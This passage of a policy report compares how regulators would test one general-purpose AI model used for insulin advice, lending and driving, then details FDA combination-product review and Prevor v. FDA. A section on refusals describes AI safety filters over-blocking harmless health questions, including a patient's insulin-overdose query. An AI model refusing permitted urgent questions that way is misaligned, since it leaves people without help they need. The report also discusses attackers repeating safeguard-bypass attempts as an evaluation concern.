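| | Insulin advice | Loan decisions | Lane changes | Frontier testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the tests cover? | The finished app | The bank's model; the reasons for each refusal | The vehicle | The model, with safeguards on and off |
| What is the comparator? | An older device, or perhaps a median clinician | The bank's own threshold | Fixed standards; a competent driver under the UN rules | Often earlier models or existing tools |
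| When does the evidence come? | Before sale, perhaps with more afterward | Usually before use; examiners see it later | Mostly after sale; before sale under type approval | Before release, then after incidents |
| Who bears the burden? | The maker | The lender for reasons; the examiner for unsafe practice | NHTSA for defects; the maker under type approval | Developers, mostly as volunteers |
| What happens after a change? | A significant one needs clearance, unless a plan covers it | The bank decides how much to retest | The carmaker can release it, but must recall defects | Testers may repeat their work |

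Two of these entries are weaker than they look. The median-clinician standard comes from the FDA's August discussion paper, which is not policy. The bank agencies' April guidance excludes generative AI, so no joint guidance covers the bank's validation of Larch itself. OCC examiners can still ask about Larch, and the bank must still give applicants reasons for its decisions.

### A safety patch changes a reviewed product

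Suppose the testers find prompts that make Larch write attack code, and the government tells Larch's developer to fix every copy. The developer retrains a safeguard, and the new version also behaves slightly differently in conversations unrelated to hacking.

The carmaker can release the new version without asking NHTSA, and the bank can retest as much as it thinks necessary. Only the insulin firm may have to wait for permission, because selling a significantly changed device without a new clearance is illegal. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a maker usually needs no new 510(k) for a change made solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity, but that exception doesn't cover a patch that also alters medical answers.

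Frequent changes also make it hard to collect enough evidence. Suppose clinicians check 50 of the app's suggestions a day and find no dangerous errors. After 60 days they have 3,000 clean cases, which by the 3/n rule support a dangerous error rate below 1 in 1,000. If Larch changes every 60 days, they have to start counting again just as they reach the target.

| Days since the last change | Clean cases | Error rate the record supports |
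|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit |
| 10 | 500 | Below 1 in 167 |
| 30 | 1,500 | Below 1 in 500 |
| 60 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |

The clinicians check about 18,000 cases a year. If the model had stayed the same all year, that record would support an error rate below 1 in 6,000. With six versions, the record for the current one supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 at best, and a much weaker bound most of the time.

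Regulatory review would be slower still. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc's insulin software. If every version of Larch needed a review that long, the FDA would clear each one 25 days after the developer had replaced it. A change control plan that covered the updates would avoid six of these reviews a year, or about 510 days in total.

The plan saves waiting time, but the firm still has to test the new version. It can make this less work by storing the 3,000 cases and running them through the new version in an afternoon. If every suggested dose is the same, the new version also has a clean record on those cases, and no clinician has to read them again. If 90 doses change, clinicians can concentrate on those 90 cases.

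This shortcut has limits. If the new version asks a patient a different question, the firm cannot faithfully replay the rest of the conversation, because nobody knows what the patient would have answered. And if the firm keeps adjusting the app until it passes the same 3,000 cases, passing becomes weaker evidence that the app will work for new patients, so the firm would need to add fresh cases with each version.

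The firm could also negotiate a right to stay on a fixed version, as Innolitics advises device makers to do. The developer could then patch other customers' copies while the FDA reviews the change. With that right or a suitable plan, the demands add to the work but don't conflict.

The demands become a strict conflict if an authority orders an immediate change to every copy of the model, the change is significant for the device, and no plan covers it. The firm could then obey both rules only by withdrawing the app from patients who rely on it until someone with authority over both demands decided which took priority.

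### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Safeguard testers count harmful answers, so a model can improve its score by refusing more, but the FDA's device center counts excessive refusal as a failure. Suppose a patient tells Larch that she has injected 40 units of insulin instead of 14 and asks how soon it will become dangerous. A filter meant to stop poisoners might block the question. This would not lower the filter's test score, but the patient could die as a result.

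Developers make this trade-off deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss dangerous ones. After the export-control order of June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique that had prompted the order. The filter succeeds in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

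Safety filters also affected health questions. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* during Claude Fable 5's first deployment, before the order. After the model returned in July, some users complained that basic biology questions were blocked, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. It is hard to blame the government for those blocks, because the order concerned hacking and Fable already had biology safeguards.

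Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocks on biology questions fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests, and that users should see far fewer when they ask about symptoms or lab results. If the revised filter still catches as many dangerous requests, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary for safety and happened because the filter was crude.

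When Fable's new cybersecurity filter blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the insulin app worked this way, patients with the most alarming questions might get answers from a model the firm had never tested for that purpose. The firm would have to test both models or send those patients to a person.

A developer can also give different customers different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of trusted partners. Larch's developer could give the insulin firm a filter that allows questions about overdoses but still blocks help with hacking, which the app's users don't need.

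So these demands add up too, and meeting them all takes extra engineering work. They would strictly conflict only if regulators set a minimum for how many dangerous requests a configuration must block and a maximum for how many harmless ones the same configuration may block, and no available filter could meet both. No regulator appears to have set such a pair of figures.

### Individual reasons and average accuracy

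Lenders have long had to choose between models that predict well and models that are easy to explain. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods of predicting default on 14 sets of loan data. Recent models pretrained on large collections of tables, many of them synthetic, had the best average results. A lender can use such a model without retraining it for its own loans.

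A bank that looked only at those averages would choose a pretrained model, and might struggle to write truthful refusal notices. But no US rule requires a bank to use the most accurate model. Baesens and colleagues review research on models that people can interpret directly, which are often almost as accurate. The duty to give reasons therefore limits which models the bank can use, but it doesn't conflict with the demand for validation. If nobody can extract reliable reasons from Larch, the bank can use it to read documents and use a scorecard to make the decision.

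Insulin advice raises a similar issue. Patients have no equivalent of the refusal notice, but a firm that offered Larch's insulin advice only to doctors might still want good reasons for each suggestion. The product could then qualify for the exclusion for software whose recommendations doctors can check themselves.

### Trade secrets

To assess the risks of its app properly, the insulin firm would like to know what data Larch was trained on, where it tends to fail and when it will change. Hall Render points out that the underlying model can influence a device's refusals, content policies and output format. The developer may want to keep much of this from competitors, and from customers who might become competitors.

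The rules on disclosure and secrecy apply to different companies, so they don't conflict. The FDA requires the device maker to show that its product is safe. Trade-secret law protects the model developer's information but leaves the developer free to share it. In the United States, generally no one has a duty to pass that information to the device maker, which leaves a gap. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledged in its August paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap by requiring developers to document a model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, while still protecting trade secrets.

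Some secrecy also protects the public. A list of prompts that defeat Larch's safeguards would help device makers test their products, but it would help attackers even more. If the developer sent it to 300 companies, one of them would probably leak it. The developer could safely tell every company which subjects the failures involved and how often they occurred, and show the full list only to regulators.

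Banks have the same problem with vendors that withhold their code or data, but a large bank can threaten to buy elsewhere. A small device maker has much less bargaining power and might have to repeat its clinical tests if it changed suppliers.

### The same error rate under four comparators

Suppose each reviewer found that Larch failed once in every 1,000 trials. The figure would mean something different to each of them.

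Under the FDA's suggested comparison with a median clinician, Larch passes if the clinician makes a dangerous dosing error once in 500 cases but fails badly if the rate is one in 5,000.

The bank has more freedom because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies let it set its own performance thresholds. It might accept one misread payslip in 1,000, particularly if applicants can correct the mistake.

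The same rate would be far too high in the car, where a driver who asked for 20 lane changes a day would get an unsafe one about every 50 days.

For a safeguard, the average matters less because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A computer can make that many attempts overnight unless the developer notices and closes the account.

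These standards concern different tasks, so Larch could meet all of them or fail only one. It has to meet them all, and passing one is not evidence that it would pass another.

What to compare a model with is least settled in frontier testing, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several less capable ones could also find the vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Fable had therefore added little danger compared with tools already on the market, but the government had still imposed export controls.

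Comparing a model with existing tools is a sensible way to measure how much harm it adds, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that comparison. It shouldn't be used to decide how much danger is acceptable overall, because a series of models, each only slightly worse than the last, could add up to a large increase. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to grade safeguard bypasses, and it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The companies would score each bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

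### Few documented cases

There seems to be no public case in which two regulators have given a company incompatible orders about one general-purpose model. This is only weak evidence that such conflicts will be rare, because there have been few opportunities for them to arise. Hardly any cleared medical devices use language models, the main guidance for banks excludes generative AI, and most systems that drive cars can't do other tasks.

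The best-documented conflict between model updates and slow regulatory review involved only one regulator and a model built for lending. Upstart sells a lending platform that its partner banks used to make 1.3 million loans in 2021. In 2020 the CFPB gave the company a "no-action letter", promising not to charge it with fair-lending violations over its model. In return, Upstart had to report significant changes to the model before making them.

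In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add many new variables to its model. The bureau needed time to study them, so Upstart asked it to withdraw the letter, giving up its legal protection in order to keep changing the model. According to the bureau's order, quoted by Banking Dive, Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that a proper review would not allow.

The letter may already have been losing its value, because the bureau had said a month earlier that it would put less emphasis on the program. Still, the case shows what a company may do when review is voluntary and slower than its engineers' work. The maker of a cleared insulin app could not make the same choice, because review of the app is compulsory.

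Another danger is that banning a model can hurt people who use it to defend computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They complained that it had taken the best models away from these defenders.

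No medical regulator was involved, and the customers had not received conflicting demands for evidence. But if the insulin app had depended on one of those models, an order about hacking could have left diabetic patients without advice. The app's maker would need a tested fallback, such as a second model or fixed dosing rules.

### Evidence that several regulators can reuse

Much of what reviewers want to know about Larch is the same whether it is advising a patient or reading a payslip. The developer could prepare four kinds of evidence once for each version:

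- **A description of the model**, including its version, the sources of its training data, its known limits and the developer's policy on updates.
- **Known failures.** If Larch sometimes drops a decimal point, the insulin firm should test doses and the bank should test incomes.
- **Robustness tests**, which show whether answers change when testers reword a question, add irrelevant facts or hide instructions in a document. A bad result is a warning for every use.
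- **Incident history.** If a passenger's radio once triggered a lane change, the insulin firm should check whether a television could change a patient's reported glucose reading.

Results of dangerous-capability tests apply to every product that uses the same model version, but results of safeguard tests apply only to products with the same safeguards. If the insulin firm gets a more permissive filter, testers have to examine that configuration separately.

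Each firm has to gather its own evidence of how a model performs where the firm uses it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise banks to consider further analysis whenever they extend a model beyond its original use. They also warn that similar models can carry different risks at different banks. A lender in a farming region could use the same version of Larch as a city lender, for the same kind of loan, and still need its own record of which borrowers repaid.

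## How the FDA assigns and reviews combination products

Larch's reviewers work for separate agencies under separate laws, but a drug-coated stent raises a smaller version of the same problem inside the FDA. A stent is a metal mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Tissue often grows through the mesh and narrows the artery again, so manufacturers coat many stents with a drug that slows this growth. The FDA's drug center would review the drug on its own and require substantial evidence that it works. The device center would review the uncoated stent and require a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

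The two parts also come under different manufacturing rules. Drug factories must test each batch before release and find out how long the product keeps. Device rules put more weight on the design process, including checks that the finished product does what users need. An injector prefilled with a migraine drug raises the same difficulty, since the patient needs both a good drug and a needle that delivers the full dose. If each center applied only its own rules, the manufacturer might need two approvals for one object, and perhaps neither center would check how the parts affect each other. For example, the coating on a stent can crack when a cardiologist expands the tube.

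### The statute and the types of product

Congress addressed the problem in 1990 by adding section 503(g) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers products that combine at least two of three types, namely drugs, devices and biological products (such as vaccines or gene therapies). The current version requires the FDA to assign each combination product a lead center, which may be the drug, device or biologics center.

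The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Combination Products* describes three main types:

- A single item, such as a coated stent, a prefilled syringe or a skin patch that releases a drug.
- Separate products in one package, such as a first-aid kit with bandages and antibiotic ointment.
- Products that companies supply separately but label for use together, such as a light-activated drug and the laser that activates it.

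An empty syringe that works with many drugs is only a device, and a pill that contains two drugs is only a drug.

In October 2002 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to set up the Office of Combination Products, which opened on December 24. The office assigns products to FDA centers, coordinates the centers' work and monitors the timing of reviews, but it does not review applications itself.

### Primary mode of action

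The 1990 law required the FDA to assign products by their "primary mode of action" but did not define the phrase. The FDA defined it in a final rule, *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (Federal Register, 2005). A mode of action is the way a product achieves the therapeutic effect its maker intends. "Therapeutic" here includes diagnosing or preventing disease.

The FDA first identifies the mode of action of each part of the product. A part has a biological mode of action if it acts through what the law defines as a biological product, such as a vaccine or a blood component. A part has a device mode of action if it meets the legal definition of a device, has no biological mode of action, and achieves its main purposes without acting chemically in the body or needing to be metabolized. Any other part that meets the legal definition of a drug has a drug mode of action.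 The FDA defined the categories by elimination because the legal definition of a drug also covers most devices and biological products.

The primary mode of action is the one "expected to make the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects". In the FDA's stent example, the metal tube makes that contribution by holding the artery open, while the drug plays a secondary role by keeping the artery from narrowing again, so the device center leads. The drug center leads for a disc that a surgeon implants at the site of a tumor to release chemotherapy slowly, because although the disc is partly a device, the drug prevents the tumor from returning.

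At this stage the FDA considers the intended use of the whole product, what each part is for, how long each part contributes, and any data from the company or the scientific literature. It does not ask which part is newer or more dangerous, so a familiar metal tube coated with a new and poorly understood drug could still go to the device center.

### When neither action is clearly primary

Sometimes the FDA cannot tell with "reasonable certainty" which action matters most. It takes this to mean that knowledgeable experts would still be in doubt after seeing the available data. It then follows a two-step procedure:

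1. It looks for a center that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness, taking each product as a whole. If there is one, that center leads.
2. If there is none, the lead goes to the center with the most expertise in the most significant questions of safety and effectiveness that the product raises.

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The two actions are independent. The device center regulates lenses and the drug center regulates glaucoma drugs, but in the example no center has handled a product that does both, so the FDA goes to the second step. The lens is fairly routine, while the drug raises harder questions about manufacture and clinical performance, so the drug center leads.

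When another company applies with the same kind of lens, the FDA can stop at the first step, because the drug center now regulates a similar product. Following the first decision makes assignments more predictable, but it can also keep a doubtful decision in place for a long time.

The FDA checked most of its earlier assignments against the 2005 definition and found that they would not have changed. The eCFR's *Designated agency component*, the government's online text of the assignment rule, still had the 2005 wording in June 2026.

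### Requests for designation

A company that is sure which center should lead can go straight to that center. If the choice is unclear or disputed, the company can send the Office of Combination Products a request for designation, a document of up to 15 pages that describes the product and how it works. In it, the company must recommend a lead center, using the same test that the FDA uses.

The Office has 60 days from the filing date to answer. If it misses the deadline, the center that the company recommended becomes the lead center, according to the regulation's text on the legal reference site FindLaw. The company must still convince that center that the product is safe and effective.

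The FDA cannot easily reassign a product to another center. If it wants to do so without the company's consent, the company can object in writing, and the FDA must then give its reasons within 30 days. A senior official must also agree to the move, according to FindLaw's *Effect of letter of designation*. A company can therefore plan its studies around one center's expectations with little fear that another will take over halfway through.

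Companies can also send an informal version, known as a Pre-RFD, and get an answer that does not bind the FDA. This suits a company that is still changing its design or wants advice before committing to a recommendation. No law sets a deadline for these answers, but the Office aims for 60 days, according to its director (Al-Faruque, 2025, *OCP director*). In November 2025, the FDA revised its instructions for informal requests, mostly to match what it was already asking companies to provide, according to *Revised Pre-RFD guidance reflects FDA's efforts to clarify Pre-RFD process*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

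### One application and two sets of reviewers

Whichever center leads the review, the company must supply evidence for each part of the product. The FDA's *Principles of Premarket Pathways for Combination Products* (2022) explains that the agency generally expects one application, of the type the lead center uses. That application should allow an evaluation of each part "substantially similar" to the one it would get in a separate application, so a company cannot avoid questions about a drug by attaching it to a device.

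The secondary part may still need different evidence than it would on its own. For example, a drug that coats a catheter to prevent clots may act mainly at the catheter's surface, at a much lower dose than a patient would swallow. Its effect on nearby tissue then matters more, and some questions about its effects on the rest of the body matter less.

The FDA's *Inter-Center Consult Request Process* (2018) sets out for staff how the lead center formally consults other centers. Soon after the application arrives, the lead center decides what outside expertise it needs. It then sends the other center specific questions, references to the relevant pages and a due date. The other center assigns a reviewer, who joins the lead center's team and can attend its meetings with the company. If nobody knows who has the right expertise, the Office of Combination Products brings the centers together to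 find out.

The consulted reviewer is supposed to answer only the questions the lead center asks. A reviewer who notices something else can raise it, but the lead center decides whether to widen the request. This keeps the work manageable, though the lead center has to know enough about the other field to ask sensible questions.

The company normally deals only with the lead center, which passes on requests from the others. Under section 503(g), the lead center's communications to the company count as coming from all the centers involved, as far as the law and those centers' requirements allow. The lead center may reject another center's advice, but it should discuss the disagreement before it acts.

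Who settles a dispute depends on what the dispute is about.

| Dispute | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which center should lead | The Office of Combination Products |
| Whether a review is taking too long | The Office of Combination Products |
| A company's objection to the scientific review | The lead center first, then the FDA commissioner |
| A scientific disagreement between centers | Managers in both centers, then the center directors, then the commissioner |

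The FDA (2014) wants its staff to settle disagreements between centers informally and at the lowest level possible. The aim is "alignment", meaning that everyone involved will support the decision even if some would have chosen differently. Work on the application normally continues in the meantime. The commissioner's authority over both centers affects these disagreements even when it isn't used, because each center knows the dispute can be settled without its consent.

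### What the 2016 Cures Act changed

Part of the 21st Century Cures Act, which took effect in December 2016, only confirmed existing practice. Congress put the FDA's definition of primary mode of action into the statute and told the agency to use a single application "whenever appropriate". Shapiro and Karst (2016), in *Cures Act Changes Regarding the Regulation of Combination Products*, call the single-application provision "a nudge", because the FDA could already do this and often did.

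Congress also responded to complaints that the FDA favored its drug center. David Fox, a former FDA lawyer, argued that the agency sent almost every combination product with a chemical action there, according to FDAnews' *Cures Act Leaves Combination Product Issues Unresolved* (2017). Since 2016, the FDA may not decide that a product's primary action is that of a drug or biological product "solely because" the product has some chemical action in or on the body. Fox thought the change did not go far enough. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, objected that parts of the FDA's 2018 proposed rule on the subject departed from the Cures Act's wording, according to RAPS's *AdvaMed Raises Questions With FDA's Combo Product Proposed Rule* (2018).

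A company that disagrees with the FDA about a product's primary mode of action can now demand a scientific explanation. It can also propose studies to show how much the chemical action matters. The two sides have up to 90 days to agree on a design, and the FDA must consider the results, but its original decision stands in the meantime. Shapiro and Karst doubt that many companies will want to pay for clinical studies whose only purpose is to decide who reviews the product. They add that such studies may be worthwhile for a product that would fail review by the wrong center.

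Companies also gained the right to meet with the FDA within 75 days of a written request to agree on the standards their product must meet. The written agreement binds the FDA unless both sides change it or a senior reviewer finds a good reason to depart from it, such as an essential new safety question. This gives the company some protection against a reviewer who changes the requirements after the company has paid for a trial.

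When part of the product is already approved, the Act also lets the FDA consider its earlier findings and ask only for what it still needs, including evidence about any added risks.

None of this helps much when two companies must cooperate. Suppose one company invents a better laser for activating another company's drug, and the drug's label would have to change before doctors could use the two together. Shapiro and Karst point out that a lack of cooperation from drug companies has blocked such products, and that the Cures Act does not appear to remove the need for that cooperation. The insulin firm in the Larch example has a similar problem if the model's developer will not share information.

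### The combined manufacturing rule

The FDA set the manufacturing rules for combination products separately, in 21 CFR Part 4. The final rule of January 2013 was "largely identical" to a 2009 proposal, according to Citeline's *FDA's Combo Product GMP Reg Speeds Ahead Unchanged*. A factory that makes a combination product as a single item or in one package can follow both the drug and device rules in full. It can instead follow one set in full and add specified parts of the other, whichever center leads the review.

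| Full set | Main additions from the other set |
|---|---|
| Drug rules | Management responsibility, design controls, control of suppliers, correcting and preventing faults; installation and servicing where relevant |
| Device rules | Testing of drug ingredients and containers, yield calculations, expiration dates, stability tests, testing before release, reserve samples; tamper-evident packaging for some drugs sold without a prescription |

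The shortcut works because the two sets largely overlap. Both require trained staff, written procedures, suitable equipment and good records, and a factory gains nothing by proving this twice. The additions cover what the chosen set lacks. A drug factory that starts making prefilled injectors may never have needed formal design controls, which would require it to check, for example, whether patients with arthritis can press the button. Products that also contain a biological product must meet further requirements.

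The rule borrows from two systems, so a change in one affects factories that mainly follow the other. On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced its device quality rule with one based on an international standard, ISO 13485. Hogan Lovells' *New device QMSR includes significant changes for combination products* reports that the change is especially significant for products approved through the drug and biologics centers. Part 4 also covers safety reports after a product goes on sale.

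### A drug-coated stent from assignment to approval

Suppose a company coats a new stent with a drug that another company already sells as a tablet. The assignment is clear from the FDA's own example, so the company can go to the device center without a request for designation. It would seek permission for a clinical trial through the device route, but would also include the drug information that a drug trial normally requires.

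The company then asks for a meeting to agree on the evidence. A 510(k) is unlikely to work if its only comparison is a bare stent, because the drug raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The stent is a high-risk device, so it needs premarket approval, and the company has to show that the whole product is safe and effective. The device center makes the decision and consults the drug center about the coating. The two centers might divide the evidence as follows.

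| Evidence | Center that mainly examines it | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and fatigue of the metal | Device | A strut breaks after years of heartbeats |
| Placement in the artery | Device | The tube slips off the balloon that carries it |
| Purity and stability of the drug | Drug | The drug breaks down before the stent's expiration date |
| Toxicology and drug levels in the blood | Drug | The dose prevents the artery wall from healing |
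| Condition of the coating and rate of release | Both | The coating cracks and most of the drug washes away |
| Clinical trial | Device, with advice from the drug center | Arteries stay open, but more patients develop clots |

A drug reviewer would rarely see evidence like the metal tests. Ten years of heartbeats at 75 a minute comes to nearly 400 million, so engineers flex the stent much faster than a heart would and look for cracks. These tests don't show whether the drug harms the artery. A study of the tablet can't show how the drug behaves when a polymer coating holds it against the artery wall for weeks.

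Separate reviews would be most likely to miss problems in how the parts interact. Suppose the drug center finds that the stent's coating releases the right dose in a laboratory dish, and the device center finds that the tube expands correctly. The coating could still crack as the stent expands. The reviewers therefore need a test of the coated stent after expansion, and the clinical trial must use the finished product.

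Suppose the drug center wants another year of animal studies, while the device center thinks following the trial patients for longer would be enough. If their managers and directors can't agree, the commissioner can decide. The device center should then send the company one request, so the company doesn't have to work out which reviewers to satisfy.

The company may not have to repeat all the basic research on the drug. It can use the tablet maker's data with permission, or rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the drug is safe and effective, where that is scientifically appropriate. Without permission, it must address the tablet maker's patents, and a timely lawsuit could delay approval by up to 30 months. Either way, it must provide evidence about the new dose and the new place in the body.

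At the factory, the company would probably follow all the device rules and the parts of the drug rules that apply. It would test the drug in each batch before release, keep reserve samples, and base the expiration date on stability tests of the coated stent.

Some drugs that slow tissue growth in arteries also treat cancer, such as paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that manufacturers have used on stents. If the company later wanted to sell the same coated tube mainly to deliver chemotherapy to a tumor, the drug would probably provide the primary mode of action, as it does in the FDA's example of the disc. The drug center could then lead the review of the cancer use while the device center kept responsibility for the heart use. The FDA confirmed in the Federal Register in 2005 that it might assign a single product to two centers in this way.

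## What the record of combination products shows

The stent maker's product was easy to assign to a lead center, and most real companies' products seem to be too. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency received 645 original applications for combination products in fiscal year 2024 and issued only 11 formal decisions about how to classify a product or which center should lead.

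### The 60-day deadline

The FDA's first report (2003) covered only part of a year and counted only requests about combination products, so comparing it with 2024 gives only a rough measure of growth.

| | First report, 2003 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Formal requests for designation | 12 | 48 |
| Decisions | 10 | 11 |
| Decisions within 60 days | 100% | 100% |
| Average time | 36.9 days | 59 days |
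| Original applications | 49 in four months | 645 |
| Consultations between centers | 81 | 1,162 |

The FDA met its 60-day deadline every time in both periods, but it now uses nearly all the time allowed. At least six of the 11 decisions in 2024 took the full 60 days. Because a late answer would leave the choice to the company, the Office of Combination Products has a much stronger reason to meet the deadline than to finish early.

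The perfect score also leaves out most requests, because the clock starts only when the FDA accepts a request as complete. Of the 48 requests in 2024, the FDA found 34 too incomplete to consider, and companies withdrew another five. The share of incomplete requests was even higher in the two previous years, at 85 and 82 percent, according to FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025). Some incomplete requests may be repeat attempts for the same product, since many requests go through several rounds.

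The law firm behind the blog, which represented the companies in both court cases described below, partly blames the 15-page limit for formal requests. Informal requests have no page limit, so they offer a partial test of this explanation. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), which the FDA commissioned, covered 46 informal requests. The FDA had to ask for more information in 57 percent of them, usually about how the product worked or what was in it. Some companies were reluctant to supply facts that might count against the classification they wanted. Removing the page limit might help but probably would not solve the problem.

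The FDA met its voluntary 60-day target for 74 percent of the 39 informal requests it answered in 2024. FDA Law Blog compared the two routes a year earlier and concluded that Congress gets prompt action when it sets a deadline with consequences. This is plausible because the same office does much the same analysis for both. But an informal request can be far longer than 15 pages, which the FDA says can make 60 days unrealistic, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

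The blog's other complaint is that the FDA leans toward its drug center. In informal assessments of combination products, the FDA pointed 23 of 31 to that center in 2023 and 21 of 28 in 2024. We would also expect these numbers if most of the products were drugs with a delivery device attached. Prefilled syringes and similar systems made up half of all combination applications in 2024. A better test for bias would be to compare how the FDA assigned similar products, which the totals don't show.

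### Consultation between centers

The number of consultations has stayed at roughly 1,150 to 1,200 a year since 2020. In 2024, 704 of the 1,162 consultations were requests from the drug center to the device center, often for help with the engineering of an injector or other delivery device.

Companies had complained for years that the centers coordinated badly, and in 2014 the FDA's planning staff began to investigate. They held two focus groups with reviewers in the drug center and two with reviewers in the device center, then interviewed 18 managers, lawyers and other staff. The FDA's *Combination Product Review, Intercenter Consult Process Study* (2015) describes four problems:

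- The centers worked to different timelines and had different expectations about data.
- Reviewers could not quickly get into each other's databases.
- Staff did not always know where to send a question, and many questions were too vague to answer.
- The lead center did not pay for the other center's time, so reviewers sometimes gave consultations a lower priority than their own center's work.

This is good evidence of what frustrated the people doing the work, but not of how much delay each problem caused, because the planning staff did not measure review times. Most groups said they could still meet their deadlines.

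Government inspectors seem not to have audited the system. The closest substitute is an assessment by Eastern Research Group, which tracked 86 consultations on 34 applications between September 2018 and January 2020. The device center answered only 34 percent of them by the date the drug center had requested. Many had started late, since the drug center sent 56 percent of its requests within the recommended time and the device center assigned a reviewer on schedule in 38 percent of cases. Staff blamed new tracking software, uncertainty about which group to ask, and poor access to the other center's databases. The planning staff had also found the last two problems in 2015, before the FDA revised its procedures.

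Eastern Research Group nevertheless called the process "fundamentally sound" because the drug center got the expertise it needed. Reviewers sometimes emailed an answer before sending it officially, or agreed on a later date. The assessment is clearly limited because the FDA paid for it, the samples were too small to test for statistical significance, and every consultation went from the drug center to the device center. A stent maker whose application went to the device center could have a very different experience.

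Late consultations do not seem to make the FDA miss many of its deadlines for whole applications. Among combination products submitted in fiscal year 2023, the FDA met its goal for 96 percent of standard new drug applications and for all 38 of the 510(k)s. However, the FDA meets a goal whenever it acts in time, even if it refuses the application or asks for more data. A company that learns about a device problem late in the review may therefore need another round of review even when the FDA meets its deadline.

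It is still unclear whether a combination product takes longer to approve than a similar single product. Eastern Research Group found that the FDA reviewed both in much the same way, apart from the consultations, but did not test whether one took longer. Comparing average approval times would be misleading because the products and companies differ. Many combination applications are for generic copies of existing products, which are hard to compare with a new cancer pill. Large companies and those with experience of combination products were also the most likely to submit complete applications. A fair study would compare applications of the same type, for products of similar novelty, from companies with similar experience.

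Companies made no formal complaints about slow reviews of combination products in 2024. This may mean that they were satisfied, that the Office of Combination Products settled problems informally, or that few companies want to file a complaint against reviewers whose approval they need.

These figures don't show whether the FDA chose the right lead center or whether patients were safer as a result, because even a badly chosen center could answer every question on time.

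### Why companies fight over the assignment

Genus Medical Technologies, which makes a liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray, estimated that getting it cleared as a device would cost about $60,000. Getting it approved as a drug would cost more than $500,000, and keeping it on sale would cost more than $186,000 a year. By these estimates, the drug route would cost at least $1.4 million over five years. The FDA's fees also differ. In fiscal year 2015, the standard fee was $5,018 for a 510(k) device submission and $2.34 million for a new drug application with clinical data, according to Fierce Biotech.

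Competitors also care about the assignment. Bracco Diagnostics, another maker of contrast agents, supported the FDA in court against Genus. A company that has paid for drug approval has a reason to want its rivals to do the same.

### Prevor v. FDA

Prevor, a French company, makes a spray for workers who have splashed acid or alkali on their skin. The liquid, about 96 percent water, washes the chemical away and neutralizes it. Prevor told the FDA that washing accounted for about 90 percent of the effect and asked the agency to classify the spray as a device.

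By law, a product is not a device if it achieves its "primary intended purposes" through chemical action in or on the body. In October 2009 the FDA decided that the liquid was a drug because it worked "at least in part" through chemical action. The canister was a device, so the spray was a combination product. The FDA gave its drug center the lead because the liquid, not the canister, acted on the skin.

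Prevor sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia threw out the decision in *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012). The FDA had not explained why neutralizing the chemical was one of the liquid's primary purposes. It had also added the words "at least in part" to the test. Under that reading, even a trivial chemical effect could make a device count as a drug.

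The FDA reconsidered and reached the same result in 2013. This time it said that the liquid's only purpose was to prevent burns and that chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to that purpose. In 2014 the same judge accepted that purpose but rejected the new test, because contributing to a result is not the same as achieving it. The judge called the FDA's reading "erroneous and unreasonable", according to the National Law Review's *Court Rejects FDA’s Interpretation of the Statute’s Device Definition* (2014).

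In January 2015 the FDA (2015) classified the liquid as a drug for the third time, this time using the word "achieve" and relying much more on scientific evidence. A portable emergency shower must deliver at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 gallons in all, while Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon. The FDA reasoned that if so little liquid could prevent a burn, washing was unlikely to be the explanation. Prevor's own figures supported this reasoning. In one experiment, 2.25 liters of the liquid nearly neutralized a strong alkali, and Prevor calculated that the same change would have taken about 1,000 liters of water.

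Prevor won both court cases, but its product still ended up with the drug center. Under the rulings, the FDA cannot call a product a drug merely because chemistry plays some part, and it has to give scientific reasons for its conclusion. Congress added a similar limit in the Cures Act two years after the second ruling. But the judge did not say how much chemical action is enough to "achieve" a purpose, so companies whose products work in two ways still cannot be sure whether the FDA will classify those products as drugs.

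### Genus v. FDA

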